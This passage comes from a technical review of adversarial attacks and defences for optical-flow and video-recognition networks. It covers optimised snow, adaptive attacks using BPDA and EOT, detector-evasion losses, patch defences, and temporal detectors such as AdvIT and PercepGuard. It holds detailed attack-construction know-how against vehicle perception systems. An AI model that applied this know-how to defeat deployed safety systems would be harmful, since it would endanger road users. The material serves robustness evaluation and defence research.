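where $P$ projects a point in space onto the image and $T$ accounts for the camera's movement. A nearby flake looks larger and moves further across the image than a distant one, and it disappears when it passes behind an object. With $m=0$ a flake would move like a static part of the scene and pass the epipolar test.

All of these steps are differentiable. The attack starts from 3,000 random flakes and slightly adjusts their positions, colours and transparency to push the estimated flow towards zero. Schmalfuss and colleagues consider the result indistinguishable from random snow, based on example images rather than a test with viewers.

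They used Sintel, which provides the depth and camera position for every frame. The table shows the change in each network's flow, in pixels:

| Network | PCFA | Random snow | Optimised snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.77 | 11.95 | 16.83 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 13.82 | 10.29 | 16.28 |
| SpyNet | 7.83 | 6.75 | 9.94 |
| RAFT | 12.96 | 5.03 | 10.32 |
| GMA | 12.83 | 4.14 | 9.85 |
| FlowFormer | 14.68 | 3.27 | 7.10 |

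FlowFormer was the least robust network under PCFA and the most robust in snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that accurate networks detect the motion of single flakes, while less accurate ones spread that motion over the surrounding area. The ranking is only partly reversed, although they describe it as reversed, because SpyNet did about as well as RAFT and GMA in optimised snow and Robust FlowNetC did badly in every column of the results.

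The random snow is an important control because it accounts for about half of the change in RAFT's flow and most of the change in FlowNet2's. Some of the change is correct, because the flakes move.

On a subset of the frames, optimised snow changed RAFT's flow by 11.20 pixels and optimised fog by only 0.92. The fog stayed fixed in the scene, so it moved with the camera-induced motion instead of against it. Its smaller effect fits the earlier argument about stickers and walls, although fog's softer edges could also explain the difference.

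An attacker cannot arrange real snowflakes, and Schmalfuss and colleagues present the attack as a worst-case test rather than a threat on the road. Someone editing a video file could still use it with good estimates of depth and camera movement. Optimising the snow for the Sintel test set can take several days on a powerful graphics processor.

### Newer estimators and stronger attacks

Apart from the broad benchmark by Agnihotri and colleagues, few detailed whole-image results exist for estimators newer than FlowFormer. A designer who wants to use a newer one, such as SEA-RAFT, would have to run PCFA on it to get such results.

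The number of attack steps matters in such a test. *CosPGD* (2023) compares a newer attack with PGD on RAFT, again with zero flow as the target. The two performed similarly at first, but the newer attack was clearly stronger from the tenth step on. A short PGD run can therefore make an estimator look more robust than it is.

### Training and averaging as defences

The simplest defence is to train the estimator on perturbed frames. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT on frames they attacked during training, which made it more robust to new attacks of the same general kind. It also raised RAFT's error on clean frames from 5.47 to 5.96 when they trained with perturbations limited to $\epsilon=0.002$, and to 10.15 with $\epsilon=0.02$. Training at the smaller limit gave no significant protection at the larger one, so a defender who expects strong noise would have to accept nearly twice the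 error on clean frames.

Schmalfuss and colleagues used a less computationally demanding method, retraining RAFT with random snow in half of one group of training frames. The change caused by optimised snow fell from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels, and the error on clean Sintel frames also fell slightly, from 1.64 to 1.59. Retraining gave less protection against other weather, with the change under optimised rain falling from 8.02 to 5.96. The paper's main results do not include PCFA on the retrained network.

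Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, leave the weights unchanged. Their method shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, computes features for each shifted copy, moves the features back into place and averages them:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\phi(g_i x).$$

Here $g_i$ shifts the image, $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $A_i$ undoes the shift. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 copies. The scene's features should line up after realignment, but the errors caused by the noise should differ between copies and partly cancel.

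If the errors in the 49 copies were uncorrelated, averaging would reduce them to a seventh of their size. At a correlation of 0.3, it would reduce them only to about 56%. Lao and colleagues measured correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in an image classifier but did not report any for a flow network.

For optical flow, the averaging was applied to RAFT's feature extractor and tested on DAVIS, a collection of ordinary videos. The attacks, the fast gradient sign method and 10-step PGD, altered only the first frame of each pair, by at most about 10 brightness levels. The defence recovered at most 29.2% of the lost accuracy, so if an attack added 10 pixels of error, at least about 7 would remain. It recovered 7.5% of the loss in simulated snow and 3.7% in simulated rain.

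These attacks are easier to resist than PCFA, which alters both frames and optimises the perturbation more thoroughly. Lao and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on image classification, in which an attacker who knew every shift reduced one defended network's accuracy from 55.17% to 52.39%, compared with 46.37% without the defence. They argue that such attacks are impractical because memory use rises to 10.6 GB for a single small image. However, many graphics processors have more memory, and an attacker can use less by computing the gradients for one shifted copy at a time. They report no adaptive attack on optical flow, so the 29.2% applies only to an attacker who does not account for the averaging.

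## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who learns of a defence can change the attack, so a result like the 29.2% for averaging is hard to rely on.

It is safest to design the test before choosing a defence, because a preference for one defence could bias the design. Most of the design follows from the description of the attacker. The test also needs a claim precise enough for someone else to refute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, suggest the form "90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 of the range and the attacker has full access". They also advise against artificially limiting the attacker's computing time, though an attack on a live stream has a real deadline.

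Defences have a poor record under such tests. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and broke six completely and one partially. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen they selected from later conferences, although the designers of nearly all of these had run their own adaptive attacks. Patch defences had received less scrutiny, and in *PatchZero*, Xu (2023) still counted very few whose designers had considered adaptive attacks.

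### Putting the defence inside the attacked system

Let $g$ be a defence that alters a video and $f$ the model that receives the result. An attacker unaware of the defence computes $\delta$ against $f$ alone. An adaptive attacker includes the defence and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

If the defence $g$ is smooth, as averaging frames is, ordinary PGD often suffices. Many defences, however, contain a step without a usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10, and the attacker can change each value by at most 4. One pixel starts at 102, which rounds to 100, and the loss would increase if the model received a higher value there. Raising the pixel slightly still gives 100, so the gradient through the defence is zero and PGD never moves it. Raising it to 106 would give 110, which changes the model's input by 10 levels,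 compared with at most 4 without the defence.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this situation. The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass, which computes the output. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A defence that cleans a video returns something close to the original, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

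$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In the example, the model's gradient at 100 is positive, so steps of 2 take the pixel to 104 and then 106, where it rounds to a different value. Because each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, the attack usually needs more steps. In experiments by Athalye and colleagues, using the replacement in the forward pass as well was much less effective, and it failed completely against one defence.

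Random defences need a different change. If the defender starts each clip at a random frame, the gradient for one start may be of little use for another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_i$ of the defence:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_i}(x)),y\big).$$

Li and colleagues and Pony and colleagues did something similar when they trained their perturbations under cyclic shifts. One defence resized and padded images at random, and its designers had called an attack over all its random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Arguments that an adaptive attack would need too many resources, such as Lao and colleagues' argument about memory, therefore deserve some suspicion.

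*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the combination of BPDA and EOT as a popular test of purification with diffusion models. The test treats the whole purification as the identity in the backward pass, because exact gradients take too much time and memory. Tramèr and colleagues, however, recommend attacking the full defence wherever it is differentiable. A purifier that has withstood only this approximate attack may still fail against exact gradients. The same applies to the repair by Zhang and colleagues, which adjusts the video at test time until its frames agree with the estimated flow.

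### Evading a detector

A motion check may reject a video instead of altering it. The attacker then has to fool the model and also keep the detector's score $D$ below its alarm threshold $\tau$. One way is to subtract a penalty from the loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;D(x+\delta)-\tau\big).$$

The penalty is zero below the detector's threshold, so the attack doesn't make the video more consistent than it has to be. A tester has to try several values of the weight $\lambda$, because the detector catches the perturbation if $\lambda$ is too small, and the perturbation fails to fool the vision system if $\lambda$ is too large. Tramèr and colleagues recommend adding such penalties only when a simpler attack fails, because each one makes the optimisation harder.

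Their closest case to a motion check is a detector for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and flags the recording if the result differs from the beginning of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, which often failed even with no limit on the distortion. This was a sign that the attacks were weak, since an attacker with no limit should be able to succeed by replacing the whole recording.

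Tramèr and colleagues pushed the full transcript towards a target phrase and the partial transcript towards the beginning of that phrase. Matching the partial transcript to the current full transcript instead would have made the two aims conflict. Their attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median distortion it needed rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. Cutting the recording at a random point did not help the defence, because they optimised for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters at once.

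Natural recordings are consistent over time and ordinary attacks break that consistency, but the attacker could easily restore it once they aimed to. Restoring it may be harder in video, where a motion check compares millions of pixels instead of two short transcripts, but a designer has to measure how hard it is.

### Tuning the attack as hard as the defence

One of the thirteen defences combined several image classifiers trained to disagree in their wrong answers. It had no step that blocks gradients, and its designers reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to zero mostly by running standard attacks properly:

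| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test with 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of an attack that is failing for its own reasons:

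- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger limit does not increase the success rate, or an unlimited attack does not reach 100%.

The hand-drawn stripes that hurt FlowNet2 more than an optimised patch did are a similar symptom.

When a tester runs several attacks, the fair score counts a clip as correct only if the model withstands all of them. If one attack succeeds on half of the clips and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each clip.

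### Two defences that remove patches

Scheurer and colleagues followed this procedure for optical flow, with two defences that look for a patch and erase it. The first is Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), by Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018). It uses the fact that brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels inside a typical adversarial patch. LGS measures this slope at every pixel and rescales it so that the smallest value in the image becomes 0 and the largest 1. It then marks overlapping blocks in which the rescaled slope $\bar G$ is high, and darkens the marked pixels:

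$$I' = I\cdot\big(1-\text{clip}(b\,\bar G)\big),$$

where "clip" limits the value to between 0 and 1. With $b=2.3$, a pixel with brightness 200 and a rescaled slope of 0.3 drops to 62. With $b=15$, the value that Scheurer and colleagues used, it turns black.

In tests on photographs, a patch covering about 2% of the image reduced a classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%. LGS raised it to 70.90%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.56 percentage points. Naseer and colleagues also reported that LGS withstood BPDA far better than other defences.

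Later tests disagree on whether local gradients smoothing (LGS) withstands an attacker who knows it. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that white-box attacks that optimise through the preprocessing easily break LGS. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023), an attack using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lowered LGS's performance on traffic signs by only about seven percentage points. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim of robustness. The successful attacks should carry more weight, because one is enough to refute that claim, while a failed attack may have been weak.

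The second defence, Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP), comes from a 2020 study by Anand and colleagues on action recognition from optical flow. It marks pixels with large second derivatives, which measure how abruptly the slope changes. It then rechecks each marked pixel and uses colours from the surrounding area to fill in those that remain marked. The result looks more natural than the black areas that LGS leaves.

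### Building the adaptive patches

Scheurer and colleagues replaced four steps in the backward pass:

| Step | Defence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting blocks | Both | Identity |
| Checking single pixels against a threshold | ILP | Identity |
| Clipping the darkening factor | LGS | Identity between 0 and 1, zero gradient elsewhere |
| Filling in pixels | ILP | Identity for untouched pixels, zero gradient for filled ones |

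The zeros leave a gap. If the defence erases part of the patch, the attack gets no information about how to improve that part. They therefore added a term that keeps the patch smooth enough to escape detection. For ILP, the attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = S(f,\check f) + \alpha\,\lVert\Delta P\rVert,$$

where $S$ is the average cosine similarity between the flow before and after the attack, and $\Delta P$ contains the second derivatives of the patch $P$. The version for LGS uses first derivatives.

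They tried two optimisers with several step sizes and two ways of keeping the colours valid, and trained four patches for each combination. For FlowNetC with ILP, the change in flow outside the patch ranged from 3.17 pixels with the worst setting to 57.46 with the best. The worst setting had produced the strongest patch against FlowNetC without a defence, so a tester who reused it would have wrongly concluded that ILP works.

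The main results, again as the average change in flow outside the patch, are:

| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | ILP, ordinary patch | ILP, adaptive patch | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 4.66 | 55.26 | 3.75 | 23.36 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 3.11 | 3.25 | 2.97 | 3.27 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.34 | 3.36 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.29 | 4.25 | 3.34 | 4.13 |
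| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.30 | 1.67 |

ILP appears to protect FlowNetC against the ordinary patch, but the adaptive patch undoes most of the improvement. LGS still removes about two thirds of the change, though FlowNetC with LGS remains far less stable than any other network without a defence.

A defence can be more vulnerable to an attack designed for a related defence than to one designed for it. Patches designed for LGS changed the flow estimated by Robust FlowNetC with ILP by 4.21 pixels, compared with 3.25 for patches designed for ILP. A test should therefore also include attacks designed for related defences.

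### When an attack improves the output

RAFT's results look odd. ILP raised the change from 0.33 to 1.43 pixels under an ordinary patch, which was never designed to exploit it. The explanation lies partly in the metric. It compares the defended system's output on attacked frames, $f_D^A$, with its own output on clean frames, $f_D$:

$$R = \text{EPE}_{\text{outside patch}}\big(f_D,\;f_D^A\big).$$

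This metric, like the robustness measure of Schmalfuss and colleagues, leaves out the true flow. Suppose the true movement is 10 pixels, and a defence damages the clean frames so badly that the network estimates 8.6. If the estimate under attack is 10, the attack has removed the error, but the metric records a change of 1.4 pixels, as though the attack had done harm.

Something like this happened to RAFT. These are the errors against the true flow, where each attack uses the patch designed for that combination of network and defence:

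| System | Error on clean frames | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| RAFT with ILP | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| RAFT with LGS | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 84.48 |
| FlowNetC with ILP | 16.46 | 65.02 |
| FlowNetC with LGS | 16.70 | 34.41 |

The adaptive patch halved the error of RAFT with ILP. On clean frames, with no patch to find, ILP erases sharp details across the scene, including some that RAFT needs. When a patch has very sharp edges, ILP erases the patch instead, so RAFT keeps more of those details.

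Rescaling the slopes probably explains this. Suppose the steepest slope in an image is 100, a car's bumper has an average slope of 20, and the defence marks blocks above 0.15. The bumper scores 0.20, so the defence erases it. If the image also contains a patch with a slope of 200, the bumper scores only 0.10 and the defence does not erase it.

Scheurer and colleagues used a hand-made checkerboard to confirm that the defence was at fault. The checkerboard changed RAFT's flow by 0.19 pixels without a defence and by 1.53 pixels with ILP, slightly more than the adaptive patch did. The error against the true flow was only 0.70 pixels.

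The metric measures how far an attacker can move the output of the whole defended system, which matters to any later component that reacts to sudden changes. It doesn't measure whether the new output is worse. For FlowNetC, measuring error would give a similar result, because the attack moves the flow a long way and almost all of that movement is error.

For RAFT, the results on clean frames are a better argument against ILP. RAFT's error with ILP and no attack is 1.36, which is higher than its error under attack without ILP, 0.80. But the experiment does not show how large an error an attacker could cause in the defended network. Scheurer and colleagues selected patches by how much they changed the flow, and a patch selected to maximise the error might do more damage than 0.68 suggests.

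They also chose the thresholds for both defences using FlowNetC and applied them to every network, so a milder setting might have harmed RAFT less. The harm also depends on the footage. On the clean version of Sintel, ILP raised RAFT's error only from 0.84 to 0.85. On the final versions of Sintel and Driving, another computer-generated dataset, it made the more accurate networks somewhat more stable. The side effects were worst on KITTI and on two other sets of real or highly detailed frames, which are closer to what a vehicle's camera records.

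### The number of clips

A small test can make a useless defence look effective by chance. Suppose an undefended classifier labels 18.5% of attacked clips correctly and a defended one 25.5%. To compare two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on its own set of clips, the usual approximation for the number of clips in each set is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

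At the 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The calculation is then

$$n = \frac{7.85\times(0.190+0.151)}{0.07^2},$$

which comes to just over 545 before rounding the intermediate values, so each condition needs about 546 clips. With only 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point improvement would run from about $-4$ to $+18$ points, and the test would detect the improvement only about 22% of the time.

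The clips must also be independent. Ten clips cut from one video share the same person, room and camera, so they provide less information than ten clips from separate videos. If the correlation between results within a video is 0.5, the required number of clips grows by a factor of $1+9\times0.5=5.5$, to about 3,000 clips from 300 videos.

Running both systems on the same clips usually reduces the number of clips needed, because only the clips on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the defence corrects errors on 10% of the clips and introduces errors on 3%, the improvement is still 7 points, but about 206 clips are enough. The attacker should still compute a separate perturbation for each system.

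### What attacks and proofs can establish

An attack that changes a model's answer proves that the model is vulnerable to a perturbation of that size. Perturbations that nobody has tried might also change its answers, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness. A better attack can lower this accuracy, as one lowered the 48% above to zero. A proof gives a lower bound on robustness by showing that no perturbation up to some size can change the answer.

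*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) computes upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius, the distance from a video's optical flow to the nearest altered flow that changes the label. The proof relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a score can change with the input. Suppose "hammer throw" leads the next label by 6 points, and the two scores can change by at most 2 and 1 points per unit of distance. The lead then shrinks by at most 3 points per unit, so no change smaller than 2 units can alter the label. Checking a sufficiently fine grid of altered flows this way also covers the flows between grid points.

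The lower bound comes from a search that works outwards through the grid from the smallest changes. The upper bound comes from a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. On one video of a hammer throw, the lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000 rounds, and the attack succeeded at 5670.31 after 20. If spread evenly over one 224 by 224 flow field with one value per position, these distances are changes of about 0.24 and 25 per position. The true limit could be anywhere between the two bounds, and the upper bound is 107 times the lower one.

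The guarantee also covers only changes to the optical flow of a single video, and the frames in the experiment were a second apart. Because the classifier reads pixels, the proof must relate distance in flow to distance in pixels. Wu and Kwiatkowska say that this relation depends on the method used to extract the flow, and they leave it unresolved.

They treated brightness separately and proved that, for the same video, brightening a frame is safe up to a distance of 548.68. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, that is about 1.4 levels across one colour frame, less than the average of 2.5 levels in the weakest flicker attacks by Pony and colleagues.

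The method is too slow for routine use. Computing the attack's gradients took about 30 minutes per frame, and a single update of the lower bound could take hours. Most evaluations of video defences will therefore have to rely on attacks, and should describe their results as upper bounds.

### What a credible evaluation reports

- What the attacker can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows, with a numerical claim that others can try to refute.
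- Error or accuracy against the truth, on clean and attacked video, with and without the defence. Any measure of how much the output changes should be separate.
- For a detector, the false alarms on ordinary video and the missed attacks at the same threshold.
- Results for the optical flow as well as for the complete system, because a classifier's accuracy can hide what happened to the flow.
- The adaptive attack in full, including its loss, the replacements in the backward pass, the number of steps and attempts, and the settings that failed.
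- Results for random and hand-made perturbations of the same size, and a curve showing success as the limit grows until the attack always succeeds.
- The score when the attacker may choose the most damaging attack for each clip.
- The number of independent videos, and a confidence interval for the difference the defence makes.
- A comparison with the simplest alternative, such as an undefended network that is already more robust.
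- Code and weights for the exact version under test. If the designer changes the defence afterwards, someone has to design a new attack for it.

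## Detecting altered frames from inconsistencies over time

A detector only decides whether somebody has altered a video. Lo and Patel (2020) point out in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* that detection does not provide the correct answer for an attacked video. However, a detector can run alongside an existing model without changing it.

### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

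Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, compare a model's output on a frame with its output on a prediction of that frame:

1. Estimate the optical flow between the current frame and each of several earlier frames.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow and use it to warp each earlier frame into a "pseudo-frame", a prediction of the current one.
3. Run the vision model on the current frame and on the pseudo-frames.
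4. Flag the current frame if the outputs differ too much.

Adversarial noise computed for one frame depends on the exact position of every pixel. Warping an earlier frame moves its pixels slightly, which removes much of the noise's effect but leaves the scene recognisable. The detector can therefore work even if the attacker has also altered the earlier frames.

The measure of disagreement depends on the task. For an object detector, Xiao and colleagues take each box found in the pseudo-frame, find the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, and average the overlaps. This measure ignores the labels, so an attack that changed a box's label from "car" to "person" without moving the box would count as perfect agreement.

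The researchers tested AdvIT on object detection, human pose estimation and segmentation, which labels every pixel. One attack made the segmentation labels spell "ICCV 2019" across the picture. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked frame gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and AdvIT reached 97% to 100% against attacks computed separately for each frame.

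Stronger perturbations were harder to detect, possibly because more of a strong perturbation remains after the warping. For object detection with one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 98.3% at a perturbation limit of 2 brightness levels to 83.5% at a limit of 32. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC at the 32-level limit to about 95%.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averaged over 30 draws of the random noise, and reported that the detection rate stayed almost the same. But the attack altered only the current frame. A pseudo-frame takes its pixels from an earlier frame, so the attacker could affect them only by disturbing the flow. Someone who controls the whole video could alter the earlier frames to match.

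An independent test gave much worse results. In *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (2024), Song, Cong and colleagues used AdvIT to protect the action classifiers C3D and I3D from three attacks. U3D adds one smooth noise pattern to many videos, StyleFool changes a video's visual style before adding noise, and Geo-Trap builds its perturbation from geometric transformations. AdvIT detected 9.2% to 31.2% of the attacked videos. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean videos from UCF-101 and 4.1% from HMDB-51, another human action dataset.

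In Song and colleagues' test, this method caught 9.2% of the attacks on HMDB-51 and flagged 4.1% of the clean videos, which is only a little better than flagging at random. The perturbations probably survive the warping, so the classifier makes the same mistake on the real frames and the predicted ones. Song and colleagues were proposing a rival defence, and they used SpyNet for optical flow and a single alarm threshold, so other settings might do better.

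### Subtracting neighbouring frames

Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, avoid optical flow altogether. For each frame $X_t$, they compute a "transition frame" by averaging its two neighbours and subtracting the frame itself:

$$X_t^{tr} = \frac{X_{t-1}+X_{t+1}}{2} - X_t.$$

Most of a still background disappears in a transition frame, which makes faint noise easier to see. If a pixel has brightness 100 in every frame and an attacker raises it to 104 in one of them, that frame's transition frame contains $-4$ at that pixel. The transition frames for the frames just before and after it contain $+2$, because the altered frame is one of their neighbours. One altered frame therefore disturbs three transition frames.

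A small network then classifies each transition frame as clean or altered. Thakur and Li trained it without any real attacks, by adding random noise of varying strength to clean transition frames. When they used noise of one fixed strength instead, the frame detection rate on an attack that altered every frame fell from 83.46% to 64.65%. A network trained on the original frames instead of the transition frames did barely better than guessing.

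The method flags a video when the network flags at least three of its frames. The results were:

| Dataset and attack | Frame detection rate | Video detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, 9 of 40 frames altered | 83.62% | 92.86% |
| UCF-101, all 40 frames altered | 83.46% | 88.25% |
| Jester, 4 of 16 frames altered | 75.9% | 80.7% |

A check took about 0.01 seconds per video. Thakur and Li tested only these two existing attacks, neither designed with knowledge of the detector.

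The three-frame rule reduces false alarms but can miss an altered frame at either end of a clip. The first and last frames each have only one neighbour, so altering either one disturbs just two transition frames. *Just One Moment* (2020) shows that changing a single frame can mislead an action classifier. If an attacker could do this with the first or last frame, the attack would trigger the rule only if the network also wrongly flagged another frame.

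### Comparing a group of inputs with clean ones

A single frame may contain too little evidence, so *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a group of inputs together. The defender keeps a reference set of clean inputs, collects a window of new ones and uses the classifier to extract features from both. A statistic measures how much the two groups differ. The method then pools the groups, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. At the 5% level, it raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones.

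USAD combines two statistics. One compares how spread out the features are. With a similarity measure $k$ that equals 1 for identical inputs, the spread of a group is

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two different members of the group. If the average similarity is 0.8 among clean inputs and 0.6 among new ones, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4. The other statistic compares how the features react to small random noise, because an attack often leaves an input close to the boundary between two classes.

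The main experiments used still images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With perturbations limited to 4 brightness levels, USAD detected the attack almost every time from a window of 10 images. In a separate experiment, an older statistic detected 59.30% of attacks with 20 images and 91.43% with 100. Zhou and colleagues report that USAD withstood an adaptive attack.

The tester sets the false-alarm rate in advance, but that rate is guaranteed only if clean windows are interchangeable with the reference set. Windows of neighbouring video frames are not, because the frames show nearly the same scene. Even without an attack, ten such frames might have an average similarity of 0.98 and a spread of 0.02, far below the spread of 0.2 in a varied reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can also cause an alarm.

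For video, the defender would therefore have to compare a clip with clean frames of the same class, and there are three difficulties with this:

- The class has to come from somewhere. If it comes from the classifier, the attack may already have changed it. When a perturbation makes ironing look like drawing, the test compares ironing with clean clips of drawing. The mismatch might expose the attack, but an honest mistake by the classifier could produce the same mismatch.
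- Every class needs enough footage that the defender knows to be clean, from a similar camera in similar light. Someone has to replace it when the camera or its surroundings change.
- Frames from one clip resemble one another, so the test should shuffle whole clips. Ten frames then count as one observation, and the advantage of a small window disappears.

### Does the object move as its label implies?

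If an attacker makes a car look like a person to an object detector, the car still moves like a car. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, used this idea to build a system called PercepGuard. A tracker gives each object a label and a sequence of boxes, each described by its position, height and width. A small recurrent network predicts the object's class from the boxes alone, and the system raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the label.

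PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of clean tracks on five classes from the driving dataset BDD100K. It needed about five frames to decide, which Man and colleagues equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But they trained and tested it on video at five frames per second, where five frames cover nearly a second. At 30 frames per second, an object moves about a sixth as far between frames, so PercepGuard would need to skip frames or have its network retrained.

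The attacks placed a patch on a car so that the object detector YOLOv3 would label it a person. An adaptive patch also changed the shape of the bounding box, from wide to tall, to evade PercepGuard. The last column of the table gives the share of all cars that the adaptive patch disguised without causing an alarm.

| Patch width in a 416-pixel image | Ordinary patches detected | Adaptive patches detected | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
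|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.63% | 98.74% | 0.92% |
| 40 pixels | 100% | 90.33% | 7.78% |
| 60 pixels | 100% | 85.67% | 12.55% |

Man and colleagues then gave the network the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera and the relative speed of the object. A tall, narrow box that stays in front of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour is unlikely to be a pedestrian. Detection of the largest adaptive patch rose to 99.35% in a driving simulator. They report no simulator result without the speeds, so some of the improvement may be due to the different data. When the attacker could also falsify both speeds, detection fell to 72.74%.

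PercepGuard was tested on real roads and in a parking garage against images shown on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a vehicle or projected onto the vehicle. It detected 43 of 45 attacks, including the adaptive ones. Some attacks used ordinary pictures of people, with no optimised pattern. Both misses were pictures of people displayed while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

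### Perturbations that leave nothing to detect

The detectors have different blind spots, and two kinds of perturbation expose most of them.

| Detector | Same pattern in every frame | Pattern that moves with a surface |
|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | Nothing to detect where the image is still | Nothing to detect if the flow is correct |
| PAT | Nothing to detect | Only what any moving texture leaves |
| USAD | Unusual features, unless the reference set contains the pattern | Unusual features |
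| PercepGuard | A wrong label that does not fit the movement | The same |

PAT misses a constant pattern because adding the same $\delta$ to every frame contributes $(\delta+\delta)/2-\delta=0$, whether or not the camera moves. The only exceptions are pixels already at the limit of the brightness range. Thakur and Li tested PAT on Li and colleagues' loop of 16 noise frames, but PAT would miss the version with a single repeated frame, which worked about as well on UCF-101. Slow flicker nearly cancels too. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly by 10 levels over a cycle of 30 frames, at most 0.22 levels remain.

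With a fixed camera, AdvIT's warping does not move the background, so a constant pattern appears in the same place in the pseudo-frame and has the same effect. When the camera moves, warping shifts the pattern and may weaken it, but smooth noise such as U3D's apparently survives.

Warping moves a printed patch to the correct place along with the surface it is on, so the model makes the same mistake on the warped frame. Man and colleagues criticize AdvIT for this, though they did not test the claim. When a patch moves, PAT's subtraction leaves traces of it, but a harmless poster that moved would leave similar traces.

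USAD does not use the order of the frames, so it can in principle detect an unusual pattern that never changes. However, if a sticker was already on the lens when the defender recorded the reference set, the test would treat it as normal.

PercepGuard can detect a patch that moves perfectly with its surface, as the monitor on the vehicle did. Unlike a check on the flow alone, it requires knowledge of how cars and people usually move. It misses a wrong label that implies similar movement to the right one, for example when an attack makes one traffic sign look like another. It also can't check an object that the attack hides completely, because the object has no track.

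### Does evading the check constrain the attacker?

Defenders can reply that a detector with blind spots is still useful if evading it forces the attacker to use a perturbation that is weaker or harder to produce. PercepGuard provides the best evidence for this. The smallest ordinary patch changed the label of 83.47% of cars, but the adaptive version changed only 73.25%, because it had to alter the bounding box as well. For the largest patch, the rates were 92.94% and 87.6%.

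Man and colleagues also changed the boxes directly to see how far an attacker would have to move them. In over 87% of 181 tracks, the changed boxes fooled the network only when their overlap with the originals was at most half of the total area the two covered. For a box 90 pixels wide, that is a sideways shift of at least 30 pixels. They estimate that a screen large enough for the most successful patch would cost about $40,000, but they extrapolated this from the prices of smaller screens.

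The constraint weakens when the attacker can alter more of the image. When a simulated projector could change over half of the pixels, PercepGuard detected only 42.35% of attacks on BDD100K. In the simulator, where it also had the two speeds, it detected 96.91% of such attacks.

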